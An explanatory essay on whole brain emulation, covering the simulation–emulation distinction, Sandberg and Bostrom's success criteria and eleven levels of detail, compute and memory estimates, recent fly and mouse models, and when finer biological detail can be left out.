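# How detailed a brain simulation must be to have a mind and not only model one

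## Simulating a brain, emulating it and having a mind

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy a brain into software. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a model of its parts and their connections, and run that model on a computer, where it should behave much as the original did. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human brain. Working models exist for worms, fruit flies and small pieces of rodent cortex, and their detail ranges from the average activity of large groups of cells to the voltage in each branch of each cell. How much of this detail a running model would need to have a mind, and not merely model one, depends partly on how brains work and partly on what minds are.

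In March 2026 the brain-emulation company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to wipe dust from its antennae, then walks on and eats. According to the company's later technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a model of a fly's brain steers the animal. The model has about 140,000 simplified nerve cells and roughly 50 million connections taken from a map of a real fly's brain. The body, a separate piece of software, has 87 joints and moves inside a physics simulator. The brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory cells in the brain model, and activity in a few of the model's output cells then makes controllers in the body turn the fly, speed it up, or start grooming or feeding.

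Three claims about this fly are easily confused. The first is that the simulated animal behaves as a fly would. The second is that the model produces that behaviour in the same way a fly's brain does. The third is that the running model has mental states of its own, so that it tastes the sugar or wants it, rather than only containing numbers that represent tasting and wanting.

People made or feared all three claims in 2026. Eon Systems co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross made a claim about inner workings when he credited the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", as reported in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to brain emulation, reported that the chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly, and it called for careful definitions and criteria of success.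 Eon was much more guarded in its technical post, where it acknowledged that its team had chosen by hand how strongly the output cells drive the body, that visual signals hardly affected what the fly did, and that the results do not prove wiring alone is enough for a fly's whole repertoire.

By September hobbyists had fly-brain models "playing" video games, and at least one Reddit user worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answered that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His technical complaints about the demonstrations are good. For instance, the maker of the game-playing fly had admitted overtraining it on a single music track, and it made little use of its visual input. But such complaints count against the claim about inner workings. They count against consciousness only if we also assume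 that a system without those workings is not conscious.

Realistic behaviour can be weak evidence about the inner workings behind it, as Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) show with a deliberately absurd model in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, to the body of a fly. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons by random assignment. An artificial neural network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the legs. It was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) to imitate recordings of real flies. The combined model walks very realistically, even though a worm's nervous system does not control legs. Only the output network learned, and Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the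 worm's. The journal's reviewers judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but wanted more extensive analyses. The company's fly is a better model because its wiring comes from the right animal, but its gait also comes from controllers that learned to imitate flies, so the quality of its walking is no evidence about the brain model.

"Mind" here covers both thought (perceiving, remembering, believing, wanting) and experience (the fact that being in some of these states feels like something). One might exist without the other, and much of the literature concerns only experience, usually called "consciousness". Where an author discusses only consciousness, the summary of that author's view is limited to consciousness too.

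### Neurons, wiring maps and causal roles

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. A typical neuron adds up its inputs until its voltage crosses a threshold, then fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along a fibre towards other cells. (Most of the roundworm's neurons do not spike and pass on graded voltages.) The spike arrives at synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on the next, typically by releasing a chemical that raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. How a neuron responds to its inputs depends heavily on its ion channels, proteins in the cell's membrane that let charged atoms through. The configuration of channels varies from cell to cell, so in principle every neuron behaves differently. Modelling would be hopeless if each one had to be measured separately. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* presents neuron types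 as the only hope of avoiding this, since measurements on a few neurons of a type may serve for the rest.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. Mineault explains that it can be written as a matrix in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if the connection is inhibitory. The matrix lacks the strength of each synapse, its delay and the electrical properties of the cells, so a modeller has to measure these, guess them or fit them to data. The models that need the least computation use point neurons, which have no spatial shape. In the most common kind, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage accumulates with input, leaks away over time and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold. Compartment models divide each neuron into segments, each with its own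 voltage and ion channels. Plasticity and neuromodulators also come up often. Plasticity means lasting changes in the connections, and neuromodulators are chemical signals that change how neurons or synapses respond, often over a wide area and for a long time.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses pain as an example. Tissue damage causes pain, which causes the belief that one is in pain, the desire for relief, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the injured part. For a functionalist, any inner state with those causes and effects is pain, whatever it consists of.

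Multiple realizability is the thesis that the same mental state can occur in systems made of different physical parts. Hilary Putnam introduced it to the philosophy of mind. In a 1967 paper, he pointed to mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses, which all seem capable of pain although their nervous systems differ greatly, and added possible cases such as silicon androids and Martians full of green slime. The thesis is weaker than functionalism. Someone can accept that pain occurs in more than one material and still deny that it occurs in any computer, because the thesis doesn't specify which materials and arrangements can produce it.

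### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave the field its standard definitions. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description.

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator can, for example, let a modern computer run games for an old console. It copies what the console's processor and memory do with bits but does not track the voltages in the transistors, because those voltages affect the game only through the bits they represent. Sandberg and Bostrom note that emulating an analogue video effect, however, may require a detailed simulation of the electronics. A model is thus an emulation at a particular level of detail. Nobody yet knows which level is low enough for the brain, or whether any level above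 that of atoms lets modellers ignore what lies beneath it (a condition known as scale separation).

A footnote in the roadmap puts the distinction into symbols. A system has a state x(t), which changes under inputs I by a rule f and yields an output O(t) by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model of it has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

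The model *simulates* the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It *emulates* the system if, in addition, F = f up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The match must not be due to the form of G. (The inequality in the footnote in fact compares the states x and X, while the sentence around it speaks of outputs. The comparison of outputs is the more useful reading, since it lets a model simulate a system without sharing its inner states.)

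Suppose a device has four states, numbered 0 to 3. Each button press moves it to the next state, or from 3 back to 0, and a lamp is lit whenever the device is in state 0. A copy with states A, B, C and D that steps through them in the same order is an emulation. Another copy keeps a running total of all presses and lights its lamp whenever the total is divisible by four. Its lamp always matches the original's, but it isn't an emulation, because no one-to-one relabelling can turn a total that grows without end into a cycle of four states. G, the rule that converts the total into light, produces the match. The digital sphinx has the same defect on a larger scale. The worm's wiring supplies a richly varying state, and the trained network, acting as G, converts that state into a fly's walk.

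Taken strictly, the formal definition is too demanding for any brain model. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until the copy and the original diverge, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that as few as three neurons can behave chaotically. They suggest that because brains function despite noisy activity, it may be enough for a model's errors to stay below the level of that noise. The model then follows a course that the original brain could have taken. This seems the right standard, but it is harder to test, because the tester has to know the range of things the brain could have done as well as what it did on one occasion.

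Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with their own example, a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would draw on the memory trace itself or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. Questions outside the training data reveal that the language model is only a simulation, and interventions such as silencing a group of neurons can reveal the same about a brain model.

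Not everyone uses the words this way. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, express the same idea in different terms, describing a whole-brain emulation as a "mechanistic simulation". Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, means something close to the opposite. His emulators are purely predictive models that learn from recordings of neural activity and behaviour, without explicitly modelling the mechanism. He proposes that a sufficiently accurate one could have the same conscious states as the animal. This rests on the conjecture that conscious states depend on which neural activity occurs, not on what caused it. In support, Mitelut cites brain surgery on awake patients, in whom electrical stimulation can cause emotions, visual images and the desire to act. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because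 the electrode replaces only the usual trigger, and the living brain's own mechanisms produce the activity that follows. Still, if the conjecture were true, a system could have a mind without being an emulation in the 2008 sense.

### Criteria of success, from parts list to personal identity

Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the possible achievements of brain emulation in a hierarchy.

| Level | Name | What counts as success |
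|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of the whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A database that joins the scan to the parts list, object by object |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
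| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a human job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell the emulation from the person |
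| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original brain would have produced |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original mind, as the same person or as a survivor of that person |

Levels 1a to 2 are collections of data, not strictly emulations. Levels 3 to 5 concern activity, behaviour and causal dynamics. Level 6a concerns behaviour again, so a good enough imitation might reach it with the wrong inner workings. Only level 6b concerns the mind. Its criterion requires experience of *the same kind* as the original's and does not mention thought. A model with experiences quite unlike those of the brain it copied would fail 6b but still have a mind.

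Sandberg and Bostrom chose not to examine levels 6a, 6b and 6c, which they called poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. They included these levels for completeness and found it unclear how far success at levels 4 and 5 would entail them. They also did not expect building an emulation to resolve this, since researchers might learn everything about the brain's components and their interactions without learning how these produce consciousness or intelligence.

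They did argue that, given "some supervenience thesis", an emulation at level 3 with fine enough resolution would also achieve some or all of the other levels, and that a simulation of every particle in the brain would plausibly be fine enough. The argument depends on which thesis one assumes. The ordinary version holds that there is no mental difference without a physical difference, which implies that an atom-for-atom material copy of a brain would have the same mind. But a computer that calculates the positions of those atoms is physically nothing like a brain. To apply to the computer, the thesis would have to say that mind depends on organisation alone, which supporters and critics of functionalism disagree about.

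In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that level 6b presupposes multiple realizability, whereas the levels up to and including 6a appear to need no strong metaphysical assumption. They add that enough apparent success with brain emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. It would persuade people who already treat behaviour and brain-like activity as signs of mind. But a sceptic who thinks that a computer can copy all of a brain's activity and experience nothing expects the same successes, so they would give her no reason to change her view.

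### The "minimal brain emulation" of 2025

By 2025, models of very unequal quality were being called emulations, and the 2008 definition, which allows any "suitable level", gave no threshold for excluding the weaker ones. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore introduced the *minimal brain emulation*, a set of properties that a model must have to count as an emulation. They grade models along seven dimensions. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, on the project's website, states the minimum in words (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), and the last column of the table follows that statement.

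| Dimension | Lowest grade | Highest grade | Stated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | About the whole body | Approximately all neurons of the brain |
| Cell types | One type of neuron | Diverse types, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Diversity of cell types |
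| Plasticity | None | Full, with growth and pruning of connections | Not named |
| Neuron model | Units without spikes | Neurons with compartments | At least point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | Not named |
| Time resolution | No time, or very coarse steps | Microseconds or faster | The timescale of spikes |

The report counts a model as "whole brain", meaning it has "approximately all neurons", if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain, while the website sets the threshold at 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

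The fly-brain model behind the March 2026 video comes close to this minimum. It has point neurons that spike, a synapse-level map and nearly all the neurons. Cell types are the doubtful item, because every neuron in the model has the same electrical parameters, as Mineault points out, and the cells differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. On the website's wording, a model that never learns and has no neuromodulators could still qualify, which matters for the fly, whose makers admit that learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. (Philip Shiu, the lead author of that brain model, is also one of the report's five authors and holds equity in the company, an interest that the website declares.)

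A model could meet every item on the list and still predict badly, because Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, or how well a model's predictions match a biological reference, as a separate quantity. They also leave consciousness and the preservation of personality outside the scope of their work. When they call the choice of essential biological details "a strictly empirical question", they mean the details needed to reproduce how a brain works. Experiments on flies and worms can settle that question, at least in principle, but a philosopher could accept all their results and still doubt that any program could have experiences.

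## Eleven proposed levels of detail and what each costs

The 2008 definition allows a model to be an emulation at any suitable level of detail but doesn't specify the candidate levels. The neuroscientist John Fiala introduced a list of them at a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it for their roadmap. The levels are numbered from coarsest to finest. This numbering is separate from that of the success criteria, which run from a parts list to personal identity. The last two columns give the roadmap's 2008 estimates of what simulating a human brain at each level would require if the model ran as fast as the brain does. FLOPS are floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, per second.

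| Level | Name | What the model tracks | Memory (2008 estimate) | Computing (2008 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information and how the brain processes it, as in classic AI | None given | None given |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional units, and the links between them | 30 megabytes | None given |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Groups of neurons, their connections and their average activity | 50 terabytes | 10¹⁵ FLOPS |
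| 4 | Spiking neural network | Adds the firing of single neurons and the changing state of synapses | 8,000 terabytes | 10¹⁸ FLOPS |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and modulation within each cell | 10,000 terabytes | 10²² FLOPS |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites (the small molecules of the cell's chemistry) | 10⁶ terabytes | 10²⁵ FLOPS |
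| 7 | Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10⁷ terabytes | 10²⁶ FLOPS |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds how proteins have joined together into larger units | 10⁸ terabytes | 10²⁷ FLOPS |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds where in the cell these units are, and the cell's internal geometry | 10⁹ terabytes | 10³⁰ FLOPS |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Adds the position of each molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ terabytes | 10⁴³ FLOPS |
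| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | None given | None given |

Suppose somebody flinches at a loud bang. A level 1 model might have a module that takes "loud bang" as input and gives "flinch" as output. At level 2, activity in one brain region drives activity in the regions connected to it. Level 3 divides the regions into about a hundred million groups of roughly a thousand neurons, each group with its own average firing rate. Level 4, the level of the March 2026 fly-brain model, is the first to include individual neurons and the times of their spikes. Level 5 adds the voltage as it spreads along each cell's branches, and level 6 adds the amounts of transmitter the cells release. If the person is still afraid of bangs a month later, her neurons have probably changed which genes they use, because long-term changes in synapses require this. Only models at level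 7 and above include gene activity. Level 8 adds how proteins fit together, level 9 adds where they are in the cell, and level 10 adds the position of every molecule.

### Understanding against computing power

The coarser the model, the less computing it takes, but the more its programmer has to understand about the brain. To program the flinch at level 1, somebody has to know what the brain's threat-detecting machinery computes and in what form it passes on the result. Nobody knows this in enough detail, which is why the first row of the table is nearly empty. Sandberg and Bostrom could only guess that there might be 100 to 1,000 modules. At level 10 the programmer needs little more than the mechanics of molecules, which scientists understand well, and the flinch should come out of the calculation without anyone having to know how the brain produces it.

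Level 10 would take more than 10²⁴ machines like El Capitan, the American supercomputer that Zanichelli and colleagues use as a reference point, which runs at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. Existing simulations of individual atoms typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds and reach a few microseconds on the best hardware, but an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect molecular simulations to be useful mainly for supplying numbers to coarser models.

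More detailed models also require more measurement, since every extra quantity needs a starting value. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a coarse model needs a small amount of very complex information, such as the content of mental processes, while a fine model needs a huge amount of simple information, such as the type and position of each molecule. At level 11, the main obstacle may be scanning rather than computing, because quantum physics limits what any scan can measure. They also expect that the first emulations may have to be finer than later ones, since the builders won't yet know which details they can leave out.

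### From a threshold to ion channels

The step from level 4 to level 5 deserves a closer look, because most existing models fall on one side of it or the other. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the usual choice at level 4, needs one equation and one rule:

C dV/dt = −g_L (V − E_L) + I(t)

If V ≥ V_th, the neuron fires and V returns to V_reset.

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane and dV/dt is how fast it changes. C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to shift the voltage. The leak, with strength g_L, pulls the voltage back towards its resting value, E_L. I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons at time t. V_th is the firing threshold, and V_reset is the voltage the cell returns to after a spike.

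For example, let the cell rest at −70 millivolts, fire at −50 and reset to −70, with a leak that works over about 20 milliseconds (the value of C/g_L). A steady input that would bring the voltage to −55 never makes it fire. An input that would bring it to −40 carries it across the threshold after 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds, and the cell then fires some 45 times a second. That is nearly all that this neuron can do. Its spike has no shape or duration, and it cannot fire in bursts. The model needs one state variable per neuron, V, since everything else is a fixed setting or an input. (The synapses have variables of their own, which turn out to matter a great deal for memory.)

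Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the classic alternative in 1952, after experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Calculating a single spike from their equations took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator. Modellers at level 5 apply the membrane equation to every compartment of a neuron, each small enough to have nearly the same voltage throughout. For compartment k it reads:

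C dV_k/dt = −g_Na m³h (V_k − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V_k − E_K) − g_L (V_k − E_L) + Σ_j g_kj (V_j − V_k) + I_k(t)

The leak is still there, and I_k(t) is the input to this compartment. The first two terms on the right are new and describe the currents through sodium (Na) and potassium (K) channels. The constants g_Na and g_K set how much current could flow if all the channels of that kind were open, and E_Na and E_K are the voltages at which each current would stop. The sum over j adds the current from each neighbouring compartment, which is proportional to the voltage difference and to g_kj, the strength of the electrical link between the two.

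The letters m, h and n stand for gates in the channels. Each is a number between 0 and 1 and has its own value in every compartment. For m the rule is:

dm/dt = α_m(V_k)(1 − m) − β_m(V_k) m

Here α_m is the rate at which closed gates open and β_m the rate at which open ones close, and both depend on the voltage. The rules for h and n have the same form with different rates. When an input raises the voltage, m rises quickly, sodium flows in and the voltage climbs further. Meanwhile h falls, which shuts off the sodium channels, and n rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down. The currents produce the threshold, the reset and the shape of the spike, so the modeller doesn't have to add them separately.

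Each compartment needs four state variables (V, m, h and n), so a neuron with five compartments needs 20. How many compartments a neuron requires is a matter of judgement. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a guideline that voltages in neighbouring compartments should differ by only about 5%. This allows compartments 100 to 200 micrometres long in a long unbranched fibre, but in a heavily branched cell they have to be about 10 micrometres or shorter. Their estimate for the whole brain uses one compartment per synapse, or about 10,000 per neuron. Each has ten state variables, to leave room for more kinds of channel and for ion concentrations, which makes 100,000 variables per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report the view that two to five compartments are enough in many situations to capture how a cell's branches and its body affect each other. Level 5 therefore includes models whose numbers of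 compartments per neuron differ by a factor of thousands.

The table shows almost the same memory for levels 4 and 5 because synapses already take up most of the space at level 4. With 10,000 connections per neuron and eight bytes for each, a level 4 neuron occupies 80 kilobytes, against 100 kilobytes at level 5. The levels differ much more in computation. The roadmap assumes ten operations per connection, a thousand times a second, at level 4, and a thousand operations per compartment, ten thousand times a second, at level 5. Level 5 should therefore require a thousand times as much computation. The roadmap's table shows a gap of ten thousand only because it mistakenly gives the level 4 total as 10¹⁸, when the factors multiply to 10¹⁹.

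One compromise between the two equations is a model that Eugene Izhikevich proposed in 2003, which has two state variables and can produce bursts and many other firing patterns. In a 2004 comparison that the roadmap reprints, it reproduces 21 listed features of real neurons using 13 operations per millisecond, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model reproduces 19 using 1,200. However, its variables do not correspond to particular ion channels, which limits its use for emulation. It can match a neuron's spikes, but an experimenter can't use it to find out what happens when a drug blocks the potassium channels.

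### The estimates of 2008 and 2025

Hardware has improved greatly since 2008, but Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail is necessary. They work out two reference cases, one with integrate-and-fire neurons and simple synapses, and another with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses that weaken with use and recover. They estimate that a roundworm or fruit-fly brain fits on a single modern graphics processor (GPU), a mouse brain needs a fairly small cluster, and a human brain needs one of the largest clusters that AI companies have built.

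The mouse makes a good worked example. It has about 70 million neurons, according to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the report's co-authors. The report allows 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron:

70 million × 15 kilobytes ≈ 1 terabyte

70 million × 30 kilobytes ≈ 2 terabytes

It also allows 0.3 to 4 million operations per second for each neuron. One top GPU could do the arithmetic for the entire brain, but at 288 gigabytes it lacks the memory, so the model would have to be spread over at least four to eight of them. (Schons puts it at about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, even with the simplest neurons. The number depends on how much memory each one has.)

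By the roadmap's estimate, a mouse brain has 0.1% as many synapses as a human brain, so the 2008 estimates can be scaled to the mouse as well. The 2025 column in the next table shows the report's figures per neuron multiplied by 70 million, using the low end of each range for point neurons and the high end for five-compartment neurons.

| Mouse brain | Roadmap of 2008, scaled down | Report of 2025 |
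|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 8 terabytes, 10¹⁵ FLOPS | 1 terabyte, 2 × 10¹³ FLOPS |
| Level 5 | 10 terabytes, 10¹⁹ FLOPS | 2 terabytes, 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS |

At level 5, the estimated computing power the model requires has dropped by a factor of about 36,000. A factor of nearly 3,000 comes from using fewer compartments, and the rest from doing less computation in each one. If five compartments turn out to be too few, most of this reduction disappears. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that neither of their cases is an upper limit. Both leave out neuromodulators, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the long-term changes in synapses that would let an emulation form new memories.

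Memory has turned out to be a harder problem than speed, the opposite of what Sandberg and Bostrom expected. El Capitan exceeds the speed they published for simulating a human brain at level 4, but its 5.4 petabytes of fast memory fall short of the 8 petabytes they called for. It is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but has only 540 times the memory. Connections between processors have improved even more slowly, and a brain model uses them constantly because each spike may have to reach thousands of other cells. Schons expects the GPUs in a human-scale simulation to spend most of their time moving data.

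### What has actually run

Large simulations used to be much slower. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists one run of 1.86 billion neurons that took 2,482 seconds on Japan's K computer for each second of brain time. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs. Schons reports that this model needed 120 seconds for each second of brain time and had only about 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain.

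Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, raised the number of synapses to 100 trillion, again with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. They used 18,432 of its nodes (each roughly one computer), and the model wouldn't fit on fewer than 4,608. The run sustained 24.44 petaFLOPS, about 1% of what those nodes could do in theory. Messages between processes averaged only 357 bytes, while a network of this kind works best with packets of several thousand bytes. Many of the improvements that Feng and colleagues describe bundle small messages together or send them early.

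One of their ways of saving memory also shows how little the model has to do with any particular brain. MRI scans determined how many neurons each small block of tissue received and how strongly the blocks connect, but the program chose the individual synapses at random. It therefore doesn't have to store them, because it can generate the same synapses again from the same random seed whenever a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method wouldn't work for a real connectome, which no seed can regenerate, or for synapses that learn, since the program would have to store how each one had changed. The synapses in *CerebroSim* never change, whereas the roadmap's level 4 includes their changing states. The run shows that a computer can handle the number of parts at level 4, but it had no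 data about most of those parts.

The record simulation at level 5 is much smaller. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, a brain-research organisation, describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, each divided into many compartments, and 26 billion synapses. It ran on Fugaku, another Japanese supercomputer, and used 145,728 nodes, more than nine tenths of the machine, according to Feng and colleagues. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model and co-authored the 2025 report, told GeekWire that simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain now look technically feasible. He cautioned that a model can run and still be incomplete or wrong, and that biological realism would require far more experimental data and model building.

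Forecasts that take data into account are less optimistic than the hardware figures. Based on trends in brain mapping, recording and computing, Igarashi (2025), in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations*, expects a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain probably later. Missing data can limit simulations of even small brains. Schons notes that computers of the 1980s could already run enough simple neurons for a roundworm, but there is still no great model of the worm because nobody has measured the values needed to model its neurons and synapses.

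### The workshop poll of 2007

We can't tell from these costs which level is necessary. The roadmap comes closest to an answer with an informal poll of participants at the Oxford workshop on what resolution an emulation would need. The consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suggested that elements of levels 8 to 9 might be necessary, at least at first, although most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 to 5 once researchers understood the basics. The participants thought that emulation at the consensus levels would need a scan with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so a scanner needs a resolution of around 5 nanometres to follow them.

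The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom do not record how many people voted, and they thank only 13 participants by name, including philosophers and an economist as well as neuroscientists. People who accept an invitation to discuss how to emulate brains are also more likely than most to think that it can be done at a manageable level of detail. The poll does explain why the roadmap concentrates on levels 4 to 6, since Sandberg and Bostrom followed the apparent consensus while remaining open to the possibility that finer detail might matter. The organisers had kept theory of mind off the agenda, so a vote for level 5 was a guess about copying a brain's workings, not about whether the copy would have experiences.

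Some of the disagreement may have come from different ideas of what counts as success. Fiala thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, but probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, chemical signals inside the cell and random failures at synapses contribute to the brain's computations. Others thought even the first goal would require level 5.

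## When finer detail can be left out

Every model coarser than atoms leaves something out. This does no harm if modellers can predict the large-scale behaviour without the missing detail, a condition called scale separation. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that it can hold when a system's processes differ by orders of magnitude in size, duration or energy, because such processes can become uncoupled. In a laser, atoms interact with a rapidly oscillating electromagnetic field, yet an accurate model can ignore the atoms and follow only how each mode of the light (each pattern in which it can oscillate) grows and decays. A computer has a similar gap between electric currents and logical operations. NECSI's *Separation of scales* gives the example of the Earth, which is highly complex up close, but which astronomers can treat as a single point when they calculate its orbit and how that orbit responds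 to outside forces.

Sandberg and Bostrom give turbulence as a counterexample. The whirls in a turbulent fluid come in a continuous range of sizes and affect one another, so nobody can predict the large ones without simulating the small ones. But the simulation can leave out individual molecules. The standard equations of fluid flow treat the fluid as continuous, which works because molecules are far smaller than the smallest whirls. A system can therefore lack scale separation over a wide range of sizes and still have a size below which detail can be left out, and the brain might be such a system.

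Sandberg and Bostrom assume in their roadmap that at least one cut-off exists between atoms and the whole brain, and they suggest several places for it. A simple rule for a synapse's effects might replace the chemistry inside it, or concentrations might replace individual molecules. Less probably, the activity of minicolumns (narrow columns of neurons in the cortex) might replace that of single neurons. They write that if someone showed there was no cut-off, whole brain emulation would be infeasible, because finer-scale influences would keep altering events in ways the model could not reproduce. Simulating every atom would remain possible in principle, but the cost estimates put it far out of reach. In 2020, Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* still described a satisfactory cut-off as a hypothesis for discussion.

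As stated in the roadmap, the assumption is that the right data at the cut-off would be enough to meet "the higher criteria", which include having experiences. Scale separation alone can't establish this, because it concerns only prediction.

### The condition in symbols

Let x be the small-scale state of a system, f the rule that moves it forward one step, and I its inputs. A summary c turns x into a coarser state X = c(x), and the coarse model has its own rule, F. The small scale can be left out if, for every state the system is likely to be in,

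c(f(I, x)) ≈ F(I, c(x))

The left side steps the full system forward and then summarises the result, while the right side summarises first and then steps the summary forward. The two must agree within a tolerance. Unlike the relabelling in the roadmap's formal definition of emulation, c can map many small-scale states to the same coarse one, so the model needs less computation.

Suppose a patch of membrane has 1,000 identical ion channels. In each step, every closed channel has a 10% chance of opening and every open channel a 10% chance of closing. The full state lists which channels are open, and the summary is just their number. If 200 are open now, the expected number in the next step is

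200 × 0.9 + 800 × 0.1 = 260

whichever 200 they are. Chance typically moves the result by about 10 channels in either direction, so a coarse rule that always answers 260 is usually off by about 1% of the total. A rule that adds the right amount of random variation gets the statistics exactly right.

Suppose now that the channels form a ring, where open channels stay open and a closed one opens in the next step if either neighbour is open. If the 200 open channels form a single block, two more open in the next step, which makes 202. If they are evenly spaced, with four closed channels between each pair, 400 more open, which makes 600. The number of open channels is therefore no longer enough to predict how many will be open next. But we can predict this without tracking every channel if we know the lengths of the gaps between open channels, even without their positions, because every gap shrinks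 by two in each step until it closes. When a summary fails, a better summary may therefore work as well as a finer level of detail.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give exact versions of the condition. They call a large-scale process informationally closed if the full small-scale history would not improve predictions of its future:

info(past of X; future of X) = info(past of x; future of X)

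Here info(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits a provides about b. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure is equivalent to a kind of causal closure, in which an experimenter can make every intervention that matters to the large scale without checking the small-scale details. This causal interpretation is guaranteed only if researchers observe the small-scale system completely, which nobody can do for a brain.

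Closure alone is also not enough. A summary that assigns the number 1 to every possible state is closed, because its future value can be predicted perfectly from its present one, and the same is true of any quantity that never changes. A useful cut-off for the brain must be at least approximately closed and must also keep whatever the chosen criterion of success requires, such as memories or the timing of movements.

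### Errors that double

The condition covers a single step, but a brain model has to run for a great many. In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially. Take a model whose state starts out wrong by one millionth and whose error doubles at each step:

error after n steps = 10⁻⁶ × 2ⁿ

If a model starts with an error of one millionth that doubles at each step, the error is about a thousandth after 10 steps. After 20 it is 1.05, as large as the quantity itself, and you can no longer infer the original's state from the model's. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only ten steps. Leaving out fine detail has the same effect as measuring inaccurately, because it introduces a small error that the system's dynamics amplify.

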